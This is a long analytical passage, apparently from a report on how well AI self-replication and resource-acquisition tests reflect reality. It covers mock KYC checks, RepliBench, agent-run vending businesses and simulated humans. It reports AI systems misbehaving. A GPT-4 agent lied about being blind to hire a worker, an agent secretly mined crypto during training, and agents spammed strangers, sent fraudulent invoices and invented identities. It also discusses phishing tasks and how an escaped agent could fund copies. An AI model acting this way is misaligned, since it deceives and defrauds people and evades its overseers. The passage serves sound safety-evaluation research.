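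Whether a block should count as a failure depends on the purpose of the test. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that a failure on a live site mixes the agent's limits with the site's restrictions. A researcher would want to remove the blocks when comparing two models' browsing skills, but keep them when testing whether an agent could open a cloud account, since getting past the provider's checks is part of that task.

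Neither the replica studies nor the live benchmarks test a cloud signup or an identity check. Savadikar and colleagues' twins stop at the shopping cart, before payment. WebHarbor's replicas include bookings and purchases, but these only change records in a local database, and no bank has to approve them. The studies show that a mock's pages can be realistic, but not whether its decisions, such as approving a payment, can be.

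### The decision rule in a real identity check

NIST, the US government's standards institute, wrote its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) for federal agencies and other organisations that provide or use identity checks. The guidelines describe a thorough check as having three steps. The service first collects evidence and works out which single, real person the applicant claims to be. It then confirms that the evidence is genuine and checks the details against authoritative or credible sources. Finally, it confirms that the evidence belongs to the applicant.

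NIST defines three levels of assurance. The lowest, partly meant to limit automated mass enrolment, requires the service to check a person's core details against outside sources. The middle level requires more evidence and stricter checks. The highest requires the applicant to meet a trained member of staff in person and provide a biometric, such as a fingerprint. The two lower levels can run remotely, with or without a member of staff. Banks have their own legal duties to identify customers, so a bank's KYC check may not match any of these levels exactly.

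The British government guidance *Identity profiles* makes the decision almost formulaic by setting minimum scores for five checks: the strength of the evidence, its validity, the person's activity history, the risk of identity fraud, and verification that the evidence belongs to the applicant. One low-confidence profile requires one piece of evidence that scores 2 for both strength and validity, plus scores of 1 for the fraud and verification checks. It does not require an activity history.

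A programmer could put that rule into a mock in a few lines, but deciding what scores an invented person should get is harder. In a real check, much of the evidence for a score comes from records that other organisations hold. *How does a certified company establish that it's really you?* (2014), a British government blog post about an earlier identity scheme, explains that companies looked for signs of life, such as a paid utility bill or a mortgage payment, and checked lists of known fraudulent identities.

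An invented person has no history unless the evaluator writes one. Without it, a mock identity check that requires a history will reject every agent, which is no more informative than accepting every agent. If the evaluator does write a history, the agent starts with something a real customer builds up over months or years. The pass rate therefore depends partly on the quality of the documents the evaluator supplies.

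NIST also limits its definition of an applicant to natural persons, so an AI agent can't legitimately pass at any level in its own name. A mock that supplies identity documents can test whether an agent follows the procedure, uploads the right document and corrects a rejected form. It doesn't test where a real agent would get those documents, and for the legal reasons described earlier, future tests probably won't either.

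### Memory, delay and opponents who adapt

Real identity services try to stop the same applicant from enrolling repeatedly. NIST wants each applicant matched to one unique person, who then usually gets a single account. Its guidelines also cover device fingerprinting, according to *New NIST Identity Proofing and Authentication 'Bible' Out*, a blog post by Outseer, which sells fraud-prevention software. Device fingerprinting recognises a device by its characteristics, which makes duplicate or automated applications easier to spot.

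Test builders usually want each run to start with no record of earlier ones. A *WebHarbor* site takes about seven seconds to return to its starting state, and every run begins from there. This is good practice for comparing models, because otherwise the imitation bank would treat the tenth attempt as more suspicious than the first. But it also means that the bank has no record of the agent on any attempt, and a best-of-ten score hides this, among other things.

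A mock can keep some record of an agent's actions and still be fair. It could keep the record throughout a run and erase it before the next, so that an agent that sends three bad applications can't get an account for the rest of that run. This would penalize careless guessing. If a mock allows unlimited retries, an agent that makes a hundred sloppy attempts may score as well as one that reads the instructions.

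Delays are harder to reproduce, as are reviews that happen after the account opens. NIST requires the service to send a notice to a validated address after the check. If someone has used a real person's identity without permission, the notice gives the victim a chance to object after the agent has apparently succeeded. A mock service that stops at "verified" would record the same case as a pass.

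The mock could include this without a real day's wait by returning "pending" and running on a fast clock, so that a simulated day passes in a minute. It could then approve the account, request another document, or close the account after the agent has installed something on it. This would test whether an agent checks back and keeps a backup elsewhere. The delays in *WebForge* are network delays, which test only whether an agent can cope with a slow page.

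An adapting opponent is the hardest part to imitate, because a fixed mock can only contain the defences its builder knew about. Rules for identity checks change. NIST's latest revision, its first major one since 2017, expanded the fraud requirements and added recommended measures for continuous evaluation. The British government published a new edition of its guidance, *How to check someone's identity 1.0* (2026), in March. A company's private fraud rules could change much faster, because its staff can respond to new patterns of abuse without consulting anyone.

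The blocked tasks on Online-Mind2Web may show that ordinary websites tightened their defences as agents became more common, since the benchmark's builders had screened out strongly protected sites only a year earlier. The later team's browsers or network addresses may instead have attracted more suspicion. The two studies don't show which explanation is right.

A mock service with fixed rules will probably overstate success most for an agent that operates at scale. A real fraud team may overlook one unusual signup, but it can find a pattern in a hundred similar ones and block them. An evaluator could update the mock's rules between test rounds, or have a person play the fraud team, but then scores from different rounds would not be comparable.

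### AISI's self-replication scores

The best-known figures for simplified replication tasks come from RepliBench. In December 2025, AISI reported results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The tasks covered obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy, and keeping the copy running. AISI compared the five best models from the third quarter of 2025 across RepliBench's four domains. The models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at deployment and persistence.

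This order is surprising at first, because deployment is the only step on the purchase route that needs no one else's approval. The 2025 figures don't show that models can now get past a real provider's checks.

One explanation is that simplification makes some steps easier than it makes others. A test machine can reproduce nearly all the difficulty of installing a model, because software fails in the same ways regardless of who pays for the server, but a simplified purchase can't include a real bank's fraud department. If the early tasks lost most of their difficulty and the later ones lost little, models would do better on the early tasks even if those were harder in reality. Buying something may also be easier for a model than maintaining a hidden copy for weeks. The published scores can't distinguish between these explanations, so they are weak evidence about which step would stop a real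 attempt.

AISI acknowledges the limits of these simplified tasks and judges that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". In a real attempt, the system would also have to remain undetected throughout. AISI adds in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate.

The rise from 5% to 60% is still informative because both figures come from the same 11 evaluations, so a simplification that makes a task easier should help old and new models alike. It is fair to conclude that models became much better at the skills the simplified tasks still test. The 60% is not the chance of success against real companies, and it is not comparable with the Claude 3.7 Sonnet result that Air and colleagues cite, which counts the best of ten attempts.

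AISI does not appear to have published newer RepliBench scores, and the 2025 figures are probably well below what current models would achieve. On the replica websites of *WebHarbor*, the pass rate more than doubled between GPT-4.1 (released April 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), and the suite's builders already regard their test as saturated for the strongest models. A mock cloud provider with clean pages and a lenient rule would probably saturate too. Further differences between models would then show up only if the evaluator made the mock's approval harder to get.

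## Starting money and the problem of the first income

An agent that rents its computing power needs money before it can earn any. Even looking for a first customer costs it rent or API fees, whereas a person can think for free. Evaluators usually solve this problem by giving the agent money, paying for its inference (the computing a model uses whenever it runs), or providing an account that can take payments. Some tests do all three, which makes it hard to tell what the agent could have managed without that help.

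### How long starting money lasts

Suppose an agent starts with *S* dollars, costs *c* dollars a day to run, and earns nothing for the first *L* days. It survives until its first income only if *S* ≥ *cL*. After that, its daily income has to exceed *c*.

Air and colleagues put the rental price of one A100, the processor that ran their smaller models, at $1–2 an hour. That makes *c* $24–48 a day, so $500 would last about 10 to 21 days if the agent bought nothing else. Their largest open-weight model needed two H100 processors, at $5–8 an hour for the pair, so the same $500 would last about two and a half to four days.

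Rent is only one of the costs. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the break-even condition as

E[*R*] ≥ *C*<sub>inf</sub> + *C*<sub>tool</sub> + *C*<sub>cloud</sub> + *C*<sub>tx</sub> + *C*<sub>retry</sub>

Here E[*R*] is the agent's expected revenue over some period. The costs are inference, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures and retries. The last term could be large for an agent that fails often, since a failed signup can use as many tokens as a successful one.

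An agent that breaks even on average can still run out of money, because income may arrive in lumps. One that costs $40 a day and earns $1,400 once every four weeks makes a profit, but it needs $1,120 in hand to reach each payday.

Growth requires a surplus, because a new copy costs money from its first day and, unless it takes over part of an existing business, has to wait for its own income. If running an agent costs *c* dollars a day and a new copy waits *L* days for income, a parent that earns *r* dollars a day needs *cL*/(*r* − *c*) days to save enough to cover that wait. With *c* at $24 and *L* at 10 days, a parent earning $30 a day would need 40 days, and one earning $48 would need 10. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so the pace of growth for a self-funding agent would depend much more on money than on installation time. Qu and colleagues point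 out that copies also have to start faster than people shut them down.

### What each kind of help removes

Seed funding, such as the debit card in METR's phishing task, raises *S* but does not change the other two numbers, so it helps only until the money is spent.

Free inference removes most of *c*. If *c* falls to zero, the agent can look for a first customer indefinitely, and *L* stops mattering.

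A ready-made payment account lets the agent receive and spend customers' money, without changing *S* or *c*. Without one, the agent has to pass a KYC check or find customers who will pay some other way. Any delay adds to *L*, and an agent that never gets paid has an infinite *L*. Cryptocurrency makes getting paid easier, because whoever holds the key controls the wallet. Qu and colleagues note that some inference and cloud services already accept it. The agent's customers would also have to be willing to pay in it.

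*c* also depends on how the agent runs. A rented processor costs the same whether it is busy or idle. An agent that calls a model through an API pays by the token, so it can spend less by doing less, but the provider can block its access. Fortune (2026) reported that the effective price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by September.

An agent could try to use computing power to earn money directly, without finding a customer. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), a research team affiliated with Alibaba found an agent attempting unauthorised cryptocurrency mining during training. Mining is unlikely to cover the cost of renting a machine, because if it earned more than the rental price, the owner would probably mine with the machine instead of renting it out. Mining makes more sense for an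 agent when someone else pays for its computing power.

### Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) mainly tests whether agents stay coherent over long periods, by having them run a simulated vending machine. It comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses. Backlund and Petersson also note that acquiring capital is a necessary step in many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI.

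The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and orders by email, giving an account number for them to charge. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula determines how much the simulated customers buy at each price. A second agent, standing in for a human or a robot, fills the machine and collects the cash. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

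An agent that starts with $500 and is charged $2 a day can last 250 days without earning anything. The longest-lasting model reached 222 simulated days, so an agent that bought nothing would have finished with money left. In contrast, $500 would rent an A100 for three weeks at most. The agents also paid nothing for inference, though most runs used around 25 million tokens.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, although its worst run ended at $476. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, reached $844. Four of the nine models finished with less than $500 on average.

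Net worth included unsold stock at its wholesale price. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more than $500 in cash. Cash is the better measure for replication, since an agent can't pay a cloud provider with unsold stock.

Some failures would also have been expensive for an agent that had to pay real rent. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to restock before its order had arrived, decided that the business had failed, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept leaving its account.

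Vending-Bench 2 covers a full year and scores only the final money balance. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, its additions include adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds. The starting balance is still $500 and the fee is still $2, but an agent that did nothing would now go bankrupt before the year ended.

Scores rose quickly in 2026. In February, Futurism reported an average of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. By the end of July, Claude Opus 5 led with $11,182, according to the technology news site TechFeed. Newer models may well have passed that score. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

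A profit of $10,682 over a year is about $29 a day. That would cover an A100 at $1 an hour, with about $5 a day left over, but not at $2 an hour. At the lower price, the agent would need about six and a half weeks to save ten days' rent for another copy. This is only a rough guide to scale, because Claude Opus 5 is available through an API and has no public weights to copy, and inference charges may already have been deducted from the balance. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary, says the agent's instructions set a cost of $100 per million output tokens.

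Copies that enter the same market would also compete with each other. Andon Labs runs an Arena version in which several agents have machines at the same location and can email, trade and send each other money. TechFeed reports that in a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 earned over a third less than it averaged alone. One round is weak evidence, but it suggests that a second copy may earn less than the first.

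### Counting the cost of inference

Qu and colleagues complained in April 2026 that tests seldom measured revenue and operating costs together. Later benchmarks partly fill this gap. *CoffeeBench* (2026), for example, compares an agent's net income with its API bill. Each firm in its simulated coffee market starts with $7,000.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent 40,000 yuan and 20 simulated vending machines to run for 180 days. All 15 runs ended with more money than they started with, but four of the five models did worse on average than a simple rule-based stock-management program. Only GPT-6.1 Sol did better, with 309,000 yuan against the program's 211,000.

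The ranking changed when Shi and colleagues divided each model's gain by its API bill. GPT-6.1 Sol gained about 1,100 yuan per dollar of inference, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained about 31,000. These ratios imply bills of roughly $240 and $3 a run. An agent with little starting money might therefore do better with a cheap model that earns less.

Inference looks cheap here partly because simulated time passes quickly. An agent pays for a few minutes of thinking per simulated day. Renting an A100 for 180 real days would cost it $4,320–8,640.

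AutoVend's profits also depend on assumptions. Shi and colleagues built the demand model from a real company's sales records, but they chose the 30–60% profit margins themselves and did not validate their assumptions about how customers respond to price. The benchmark is useful for comparing agents, but it is not evidence that a real network of machines would earn enough to pay for a model's upkeep.

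### Project Vend and other real shops

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first phase used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic gave Claudius an initial balance and told it it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero.

Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. It had a web search tool, a way to keep notes, and an email tool that couldn't send real email. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee and also posed as the wholesaler.

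The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic reports that, for a time, it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up. An agent can therefore have a working payment account and still fail to collect its income.

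For the second phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser, and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. Claudius could create payment links, which let it collect money before ordering. It still could not pay for purchases itself and had to ask a human. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

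This is good evidence that agents became better at running a shop, but weaker evidence that one could support itself. People stacked the shelves, approved the purchases and rescued Claudius from bad deals, and most of the customers were colleagues who enjoyed using the shop. Less friendly customers can ruin such a business. *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked an AI-run machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

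Larger businesses have higher costs to cover before they earn a profit. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Stockholm café that Andon Labs opened in April with a budget of $21,000. Within about a month, it had taken $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000, partly on setup. The agent running the café arranged electricity and internet and opened commercial accounts with wholesalers, which shows that it could deal with real companies when it had money and a physical business behind it. It handled daily operations less well, ordering 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff.

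### Experiments in earning the first money

An agent running a vending machine already has a product people buy and a place to sell it, but an agent that starts without a business has to find something a stranger will pay for. Several experiments in 2026 came closer to testing this.

In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the first of its two attempts, Bottleneck Labs gave one agent a live phone app with 61 users and told it to grow the business. In the second, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), it told seven agents to make as much money as possible. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents thought up their own businesses and ran them in the real world. *12 Days as an Autonomous AI Agent* (kai-agent-free, 2026) is an agent's own account of trying to cover its costs. *Asking agents to make money to survive*, a post on the blog Inverted Passion, describes agents that started with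 no money in a simulated world.

| Experiment | Starting money | What the agent received | Who paid for inference | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Labs, one agent, 24 hours | $350 | Bank account, virtual card, email, phone app | Bottleneck Labs, without limit | $0 |
| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents, 72 hours | $300 each | A computer each, with finance and identity tools | Bottleneck Labs, about $2,800 | $0 |
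| Andon Labs, 15 businesses, 77 hours | $1,000 each | Bank account, debit card, card payments, hosting, email | Probably Andon Labs | A few sales, but every business lost money |
| kai-agent-free, 12 days | About $10 | Server and cryptocurrency wallet | Probably its backer | $0 |
| Inverted Passion, two agents | $0 | Simulated computer, email and Bitcoin wallet | A fixed token budget | $0 |

In the seven-agent experiment, the agents spent about $360 on real transactions, while their inference cost $2,800, or about $133 per agent per day. If each agent had paid for inference out of its own $300, the average agent would have run out of money after about 54 hours, even if it had bought nothing else. Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, which saves money for an agent that pays by the token but not for one that rents a processor.

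The agents' problem was finding customers. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, and then invoiced strangers for over $12,000 of work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately, so the result of $0 doesn't show whether anyone would have paid. Whether they would have paid matters for replication because METR's definition counts cybercrime as a way of making money.

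Andon Labs' agents found some customers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon ran five businesses each. The rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. One business, Santa Picked Up, made four sales but lost $177, and another, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two but lost $503. Both made their first sale in under four days.

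GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. It spent only $65 per business on advertising. An agent that spent nothing would have ranked higher, so a ranking by profit over three days is weak evidence of which agent would eventually support itself. The losses also probably exclude inference costs. One business lost $18, but 77 hours of inference at the average rate in Bottleneck Labs' experiment would have cost about $430.

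The Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs tests were short. Surviving 72 hours on a rented A100 would cost $72–144, less than the starting money in any of these three tests. If an agent earned nothing in three days, the test shows only that its *L*, the time to first income, is longer than three days. With $500 and a cheap enough processor, the agent would have had at least another week to find a customer. A fair test of the first income would run until the agent either earned something or could no longer pay its bills.

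### Starting with nothing

The agent called Kai came closer, in principle, to having to support itself. An anonymous backer gave it a server and about $10 in cryptocurrency, and told it to cover its server and API fees or eventually shut down. It earned nothing in 12 days. Since $10 would pay for only 5 to 10 hours on an A100, and an agent built on Claude also has API fees, the backer was probably still covering most of the costs. The account is also an anecdote rather than a designed test.

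Inverted Passion's agents had no money. One started with 10,000 tokens and the other with a million, and each could earn another million by depositing $100. At the price Fortune reported, $100 would have bought about 147 million tokens. Tokens therefore cost the agents far more than they cost a typical business.

The budget seems to have changed how the agents worked. The agent with 10,000 tokens kept checking how many it had left and dropped plans that needed more. The agent with a million tokens tried much more. It opened an account on a tipping site and transcribed images for a possible $10, but nobody approved the work. When a job platform asked for its real identity, it invented a name, birth date and address. It was still waiting on applications when it reached the 50-turn limit.

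A language model simulated the whole internet in this experiment, so it also determined whether anyone paid. A more lenient simulator could have approved the transcriptions and produced a first income of $10 from the same behaviour. Both agents concluded early on that their world was simulated, so the false identity is weak evidence of what they would do on a real platform. With only two runs, the difference between them could be due to chance.

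Evidence from ordinary online work is mixed. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which a leading agent succeeded at only 2.5% of freelance projects. They also cite a report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about $29 a day, which is enough to rent an A100 at the lowest price in the range. But websites that pay bloggers usually require a verified payee, so someone may have had to supply a verified account.

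An agent that is running out of money may turn to more harmful ways of earning it. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) found that simulated agent-run businesses often went bankrupt, and that pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose, sometimes leading them to harmful ones. A test that keeps an agent well funded would miss this behaviour.

For an agent that escapes alone, the first few hundred dollars may be the hardest to get, and a test that supplies starting money doesn't measure that difficulty. If a person launched the agent, though, starting money is realistic, as is a supplied cloud account. The test should then focus on whether the agent's income can cover its server rent before the starting money runs out.

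## People who play the humans an agent contacts

An agent that needs money or an account eventually has to get something from a person, such as a payment from a customer, a larger quota from a sales team or, if it commits crimes, a password from a victim. Evaluators seldom let the agent write to strangers. In some tests, a member of the evaluator's staff intercepts the agent's messages and writes the replies. In others, the agent deals with someone who has agreed to take part. The cheapest option is to have a language model play the person, as Andon Labs did for the wholesalers in Vending-Bench.

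*The TaskRabbit example*, by ARC Evals (METR's former name), describes an exception from 2023. A GPT-4 agent used a supplied account to hire a real worker for help with CAPTCHAs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the agent claimed to have a vision impairment. The agent still failed because the last CAPTCHA timed out, plausibly while a researcher was doing its browsing by hand.

### METR's overseers and the phishing task

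METR's phishing task used both an overseer and a consenting participant, a Harvard student. Because the student had agreed to be the target, the agent could look up a real person's web presence, which would be hard to fake. Kinniment and colleagues wrote simulation instructions for the overseer, who answered in the student's place, and the student's own reaction did not affect the score. Their rules also barred contact with people who had not consented.

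Written instructions help different overseers behave alike, but they can't cover every case, so somebody still has to judge whether a given email would have fooled the student.

The overseer also rewrote the agent's refusals, so they could be correcting the attacker and answering as the victim in the same run, after reading the attacker's whole plan. A real student would see only the email. The overseer might reject a decent email because the plan made its purpose obvious, or accept a weak one to see what the agent would do next.

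In some of its first tests, METR staff deliberately told the model that it had stolen someone's identity, to see whether it could take sensible steps from there. This is a good way to test the later steps, but it doesn't test whether the agent could steal the identity itself.

The acting made no difference to the phishing run that stalled at two hosting companies, because the agent never got its fake login page online. The agent had also researched the wrong person and made a poor copy of the university's page.

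METR's 2023 result therefore doesn't depend on how well the overseer played the student, but a newer agent's result might. Agents now handle websites and servers much better, and if one got a convincing page online, its result would depend entirely on whether the overseer thought the student would have typed in the password.

### What the stand-in decides

A human stand-in controls at least four things that the agent would otherwise have to take as it found them.

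Whether anyone replies is the easiest part of human contact to simulate wrongly, because a person or model whose job is to answer will nearly always do so, while strangers often don't. In the Bottleneck Labs experiment, the agent that spammed about 780 job seekers earned nothing.

The stand-in also determines how long the agent waits for a reply. A language model replies in seconds and an attentive overseer in minutes, while a real customer might take days. An agent that rents its own processor pays for each day of waiting. It also has to remember what it asked and why when the reply comes.

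Suspicion is harder to script, but an agent never has to defend its story to a stand-in that takes every message at face value. A sales representative might ask for a phone call or a company registration number. In AISI's August incident, a software maintainer refused when an agent pressed them to accept malicious code.

Finally, the person may report the agent. Harvard's *Phishing Awareness* page tells people to report suspected phishing with a button in Outlook or by forwarding the message to a university address. Reporting matters more than refusing because one report can protect everyone else the agent might have written to.

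Leaving reporting out of the script can greatly raise an agent's score. Suppose an agent emails strangers one at a time. Each stranger gives up a password with probability *p*, reports the email with probability *r*, and otherwise ignores it, and the first report shuts down the agent's fake page. If the agent can email as many people as it likes, its chance of getting a password before the shutdown is *p*/(*p* + *r*). With illustrative values of 2% for *p* and 6% for *r*, that chance is 25%. Without reporting, *r* is zero and the chance is 100%, even though each stranger is just as likely to give up a password.

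A cooperative script, in which the target answers at once, believes the story and never reports it, will raise the agent's score. A rigid script with only a few fixed replies can lower it, because an agent that makes a good but unexpected argument gets a useless answer. Researchers have measured both effects by running the same agent with real people and with substitutes, though not in a replication test.

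### Simulated customers and real ones

Most of this evidence comes from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. An agent handles requests such as returning an order or changing a flight. A language model normally plays the customer, and a program checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks with an agent built on GPT-5.2. They also ran the same tasks and agent with 31 language models playing the customer. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

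The simulated customers also wrote differently from people. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. People were more likely to say that something was ridiculous and to demand that the agent waive a fee. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls the tendency of simulated users to cooperate too much "benevolence bias".

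Zhou and colleagues think that this cooperation makes the agent's job easier, partly because simulated customers give all the relevant details at the start. That is plausible, but Jain and Sandhu (2026) found in *UserProxyBench* that early disclosure had little effect on success. They kept one agent, built on GPT-5.5, and changed only the model that played the customer, using seven models on 375 tasks. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on the customer model.

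In 24.4% of the agent's successes, the simulated customer had broken its own instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. One simulated customer opened a call by reciting its name and phone number. When customers gave information early, the agent's pass rate was about 4 points lower on average, though it was higher in some comparisons. In successful runs, the agent also made about one fewer tool call when the customer had said too much. A test that records only success or failure would not show that the agent had done less of the work.

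Errors by the people playing customers may explain more of the gap. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. Real customers make mistakes like some of these, but others probably come from the role-play. A participant working from a page of instructions can mix up the details of an invented order, while a real customer would know what they had bought. The 63.6% success rate with people may therefore be somewhat lower than the agent would achieve with real customers.

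The same study shows that simulated customers don't always make an agent look better. Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and gave them 18 retail tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent had never completed the hardest tasks in five runs with simulated customers, but it completed 30.8% of them with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, its success rate with people was 39.0%.

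The result for the hardest tasks needs some caution because the researchers chose tasks that the agent had failed in all five runs. Some of those failures will have been bad luck, so a higher rate on any later attempt was likely. Across all difficulty levels, the agent's rate with American participants was 45.2%, compared with a simulated average of 50%, which was set by design. That gap is much smaller than the largest one in the 31-model comparison.

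The choice of people also affects the result. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with those who spoke African American Vernacular English. A test with a single stand-in, human or simulated, can't show how results would vary across a real population.

None of these figures applies directly to replication, because the customer in τ-bench wants the agent's help, whereas a replicating agent wants something from a person who may have no reason to give it. The bias towards helpfulness probably still applies, since an evaluator would use the same kinds of model to play the stranger. It could also be larger, because a real stranger is less cooperative than a real customer.

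### When the script is too strict

A persuasion game gives the clearest evidence that a test can miss an ability when the stand-in for a human is rigid. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked a persuader to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader had full information about the proposals, while the target had only part of it. To win, the persuader had to reveal the facts that favoured its own proposal and withhold those that favoured a rival.

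The target in the first experiment was a scripted bot. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. It changed its choice only when new facts made another proposal better by its assigned values, so charm, emotion and appeals to authority had no effect. In the second experiment, people played the bot's part with the same kind of assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fitted those values.

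When the persuader could not see what the target knew or wanted, the results were:

| Persuader | Success with the scripted bot | Success with people playing its part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 6% | 51% |
| Human persuaders | 29% | 34% |

The bot's script lowered o3's score by 45 points and the human persuaders' by only 5. An evaluator who had used only the bot would have concluded that o3 was much worse than people at this kind of persuasion, even though it did at least as well as they did with human targets. o3 did persuade the bot 65% of the time when it could see the target's knowledge and values. Its weakness was asking too few questions before revealing facts, and the bot never gave a hint that could have made up for this.

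The human figures come from a small, selected sample. Moore and colleagues excluded 182 of 413 games because the person playing the target had started with a choice that didn't fit their assigned values, and o3's 51% comes from 43 games. Sampling error could move that figure by 15 points in either direction, but it would still be far above 6%.

In a replication test, a simulated bank clerk or sales representative with a few fixed lines could understate an agent's ability, whereas the usual worry is that stand-ins overstate it. The agent might have persuaded a real clerk by being friendly and persistent, but it would get no credit for this with a scripted one. A low score with a scripted person is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe.

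### Minds that change too easily

A language model playing a victim or a customer has to change its mind at a realistic rate. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, by Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), compares how people and models change their minds. People discussed claims, such as the claim that social media makes people stupid, with a persuader built on GPT-5. After each of its messages, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100.

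The people fell into two groups of similar size. One group barely changed their beliefs, while the other changed them a lot early on and then drifted partly back. Language models that simply played the target did not reproduce these patterns well. A separate model rated their conversations 64.7 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80.0 for the real people's. A simulated target scored 81.3 when the researchers tracked its beliefs as explicit probabilities and updated them after each message.

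Since the judge was a language model, these ratings show only roughly how human the targets were. In a second comparison, with a naive persuader, the plain language model shifted towards the persuader's position by 0.076 on average, while the target with explicit beliefs shifted away by 0.069. If the target with explicit beliefs is closer to how people behave, a test that uses a plain language model as the phishing victim could score an email as a success when it would put a real person off.

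Simulated victims also have fewer ways to respond than real people. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), a study of scam dialogues between language models, notes that real people have emotional responses and can act outside the chat. A real target might call the bank or ask a colleague whether the email looks right. A simulated target can do this only if the evaluator builds in that option.

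Consenting participants have the reverse problem, because they know that something may be wrong. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), which presents a system that warns people during scam calls, could not ethically run real scams, so it told participants that each call might be fraudulent, and they were highly suspicious from the start. METR would probably have had the same difficulty if it had let its student answer the emails. A consenting participant can therefore make an agent look worse at deception than it is, while a compliant language model makes it look better. Averaging the two would give the true rate only if the errors happened to be equal.

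### Building a more realistic stand-in

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) found that telling a compliant language model to be difficult barely lowered agents' success for most kinds of difficult behaviour. Simulators that the researchers built specifically to be uncooperative lowered it substantially. These simulators still passed on the information the agent needed, without which the task would have been impossible.

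Other attempts at prompting have had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues narrowed some of the gaps they had found by telling simulated customers to be less polite. Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on what they had learned about real customers and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index, and the agent's success rates moved further from its success rates with real people. Evaluators therefore can't assume that adding "be suspicious" to a prompt makes a simulated victim realistic.

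A stronger model doesn't necessarily follow its instructions better when playing a person, either. Jain and Sandhu tested an agent on telecom tasks with two different models in the customer's role. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed all of its instructions in only 47% of the conversations, while the much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini did so in 74%. The agent's success rate was 94.7% with each model, so an evaluator who looked only at that score would have missed the difference.

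Methods for checking simulated users also miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) made a simulated user worse in ten ways and tested whether four existing methods would give it a lower score. The best two methods caught six faults each, and one caught none. All four missed a simulated user that favoured a particular agent, although this changed how the agents ranked. Some combined scores were even higher for simulated users that accepted broken work. The team's own method caught all ten faults, but the team had also chosen the faults.

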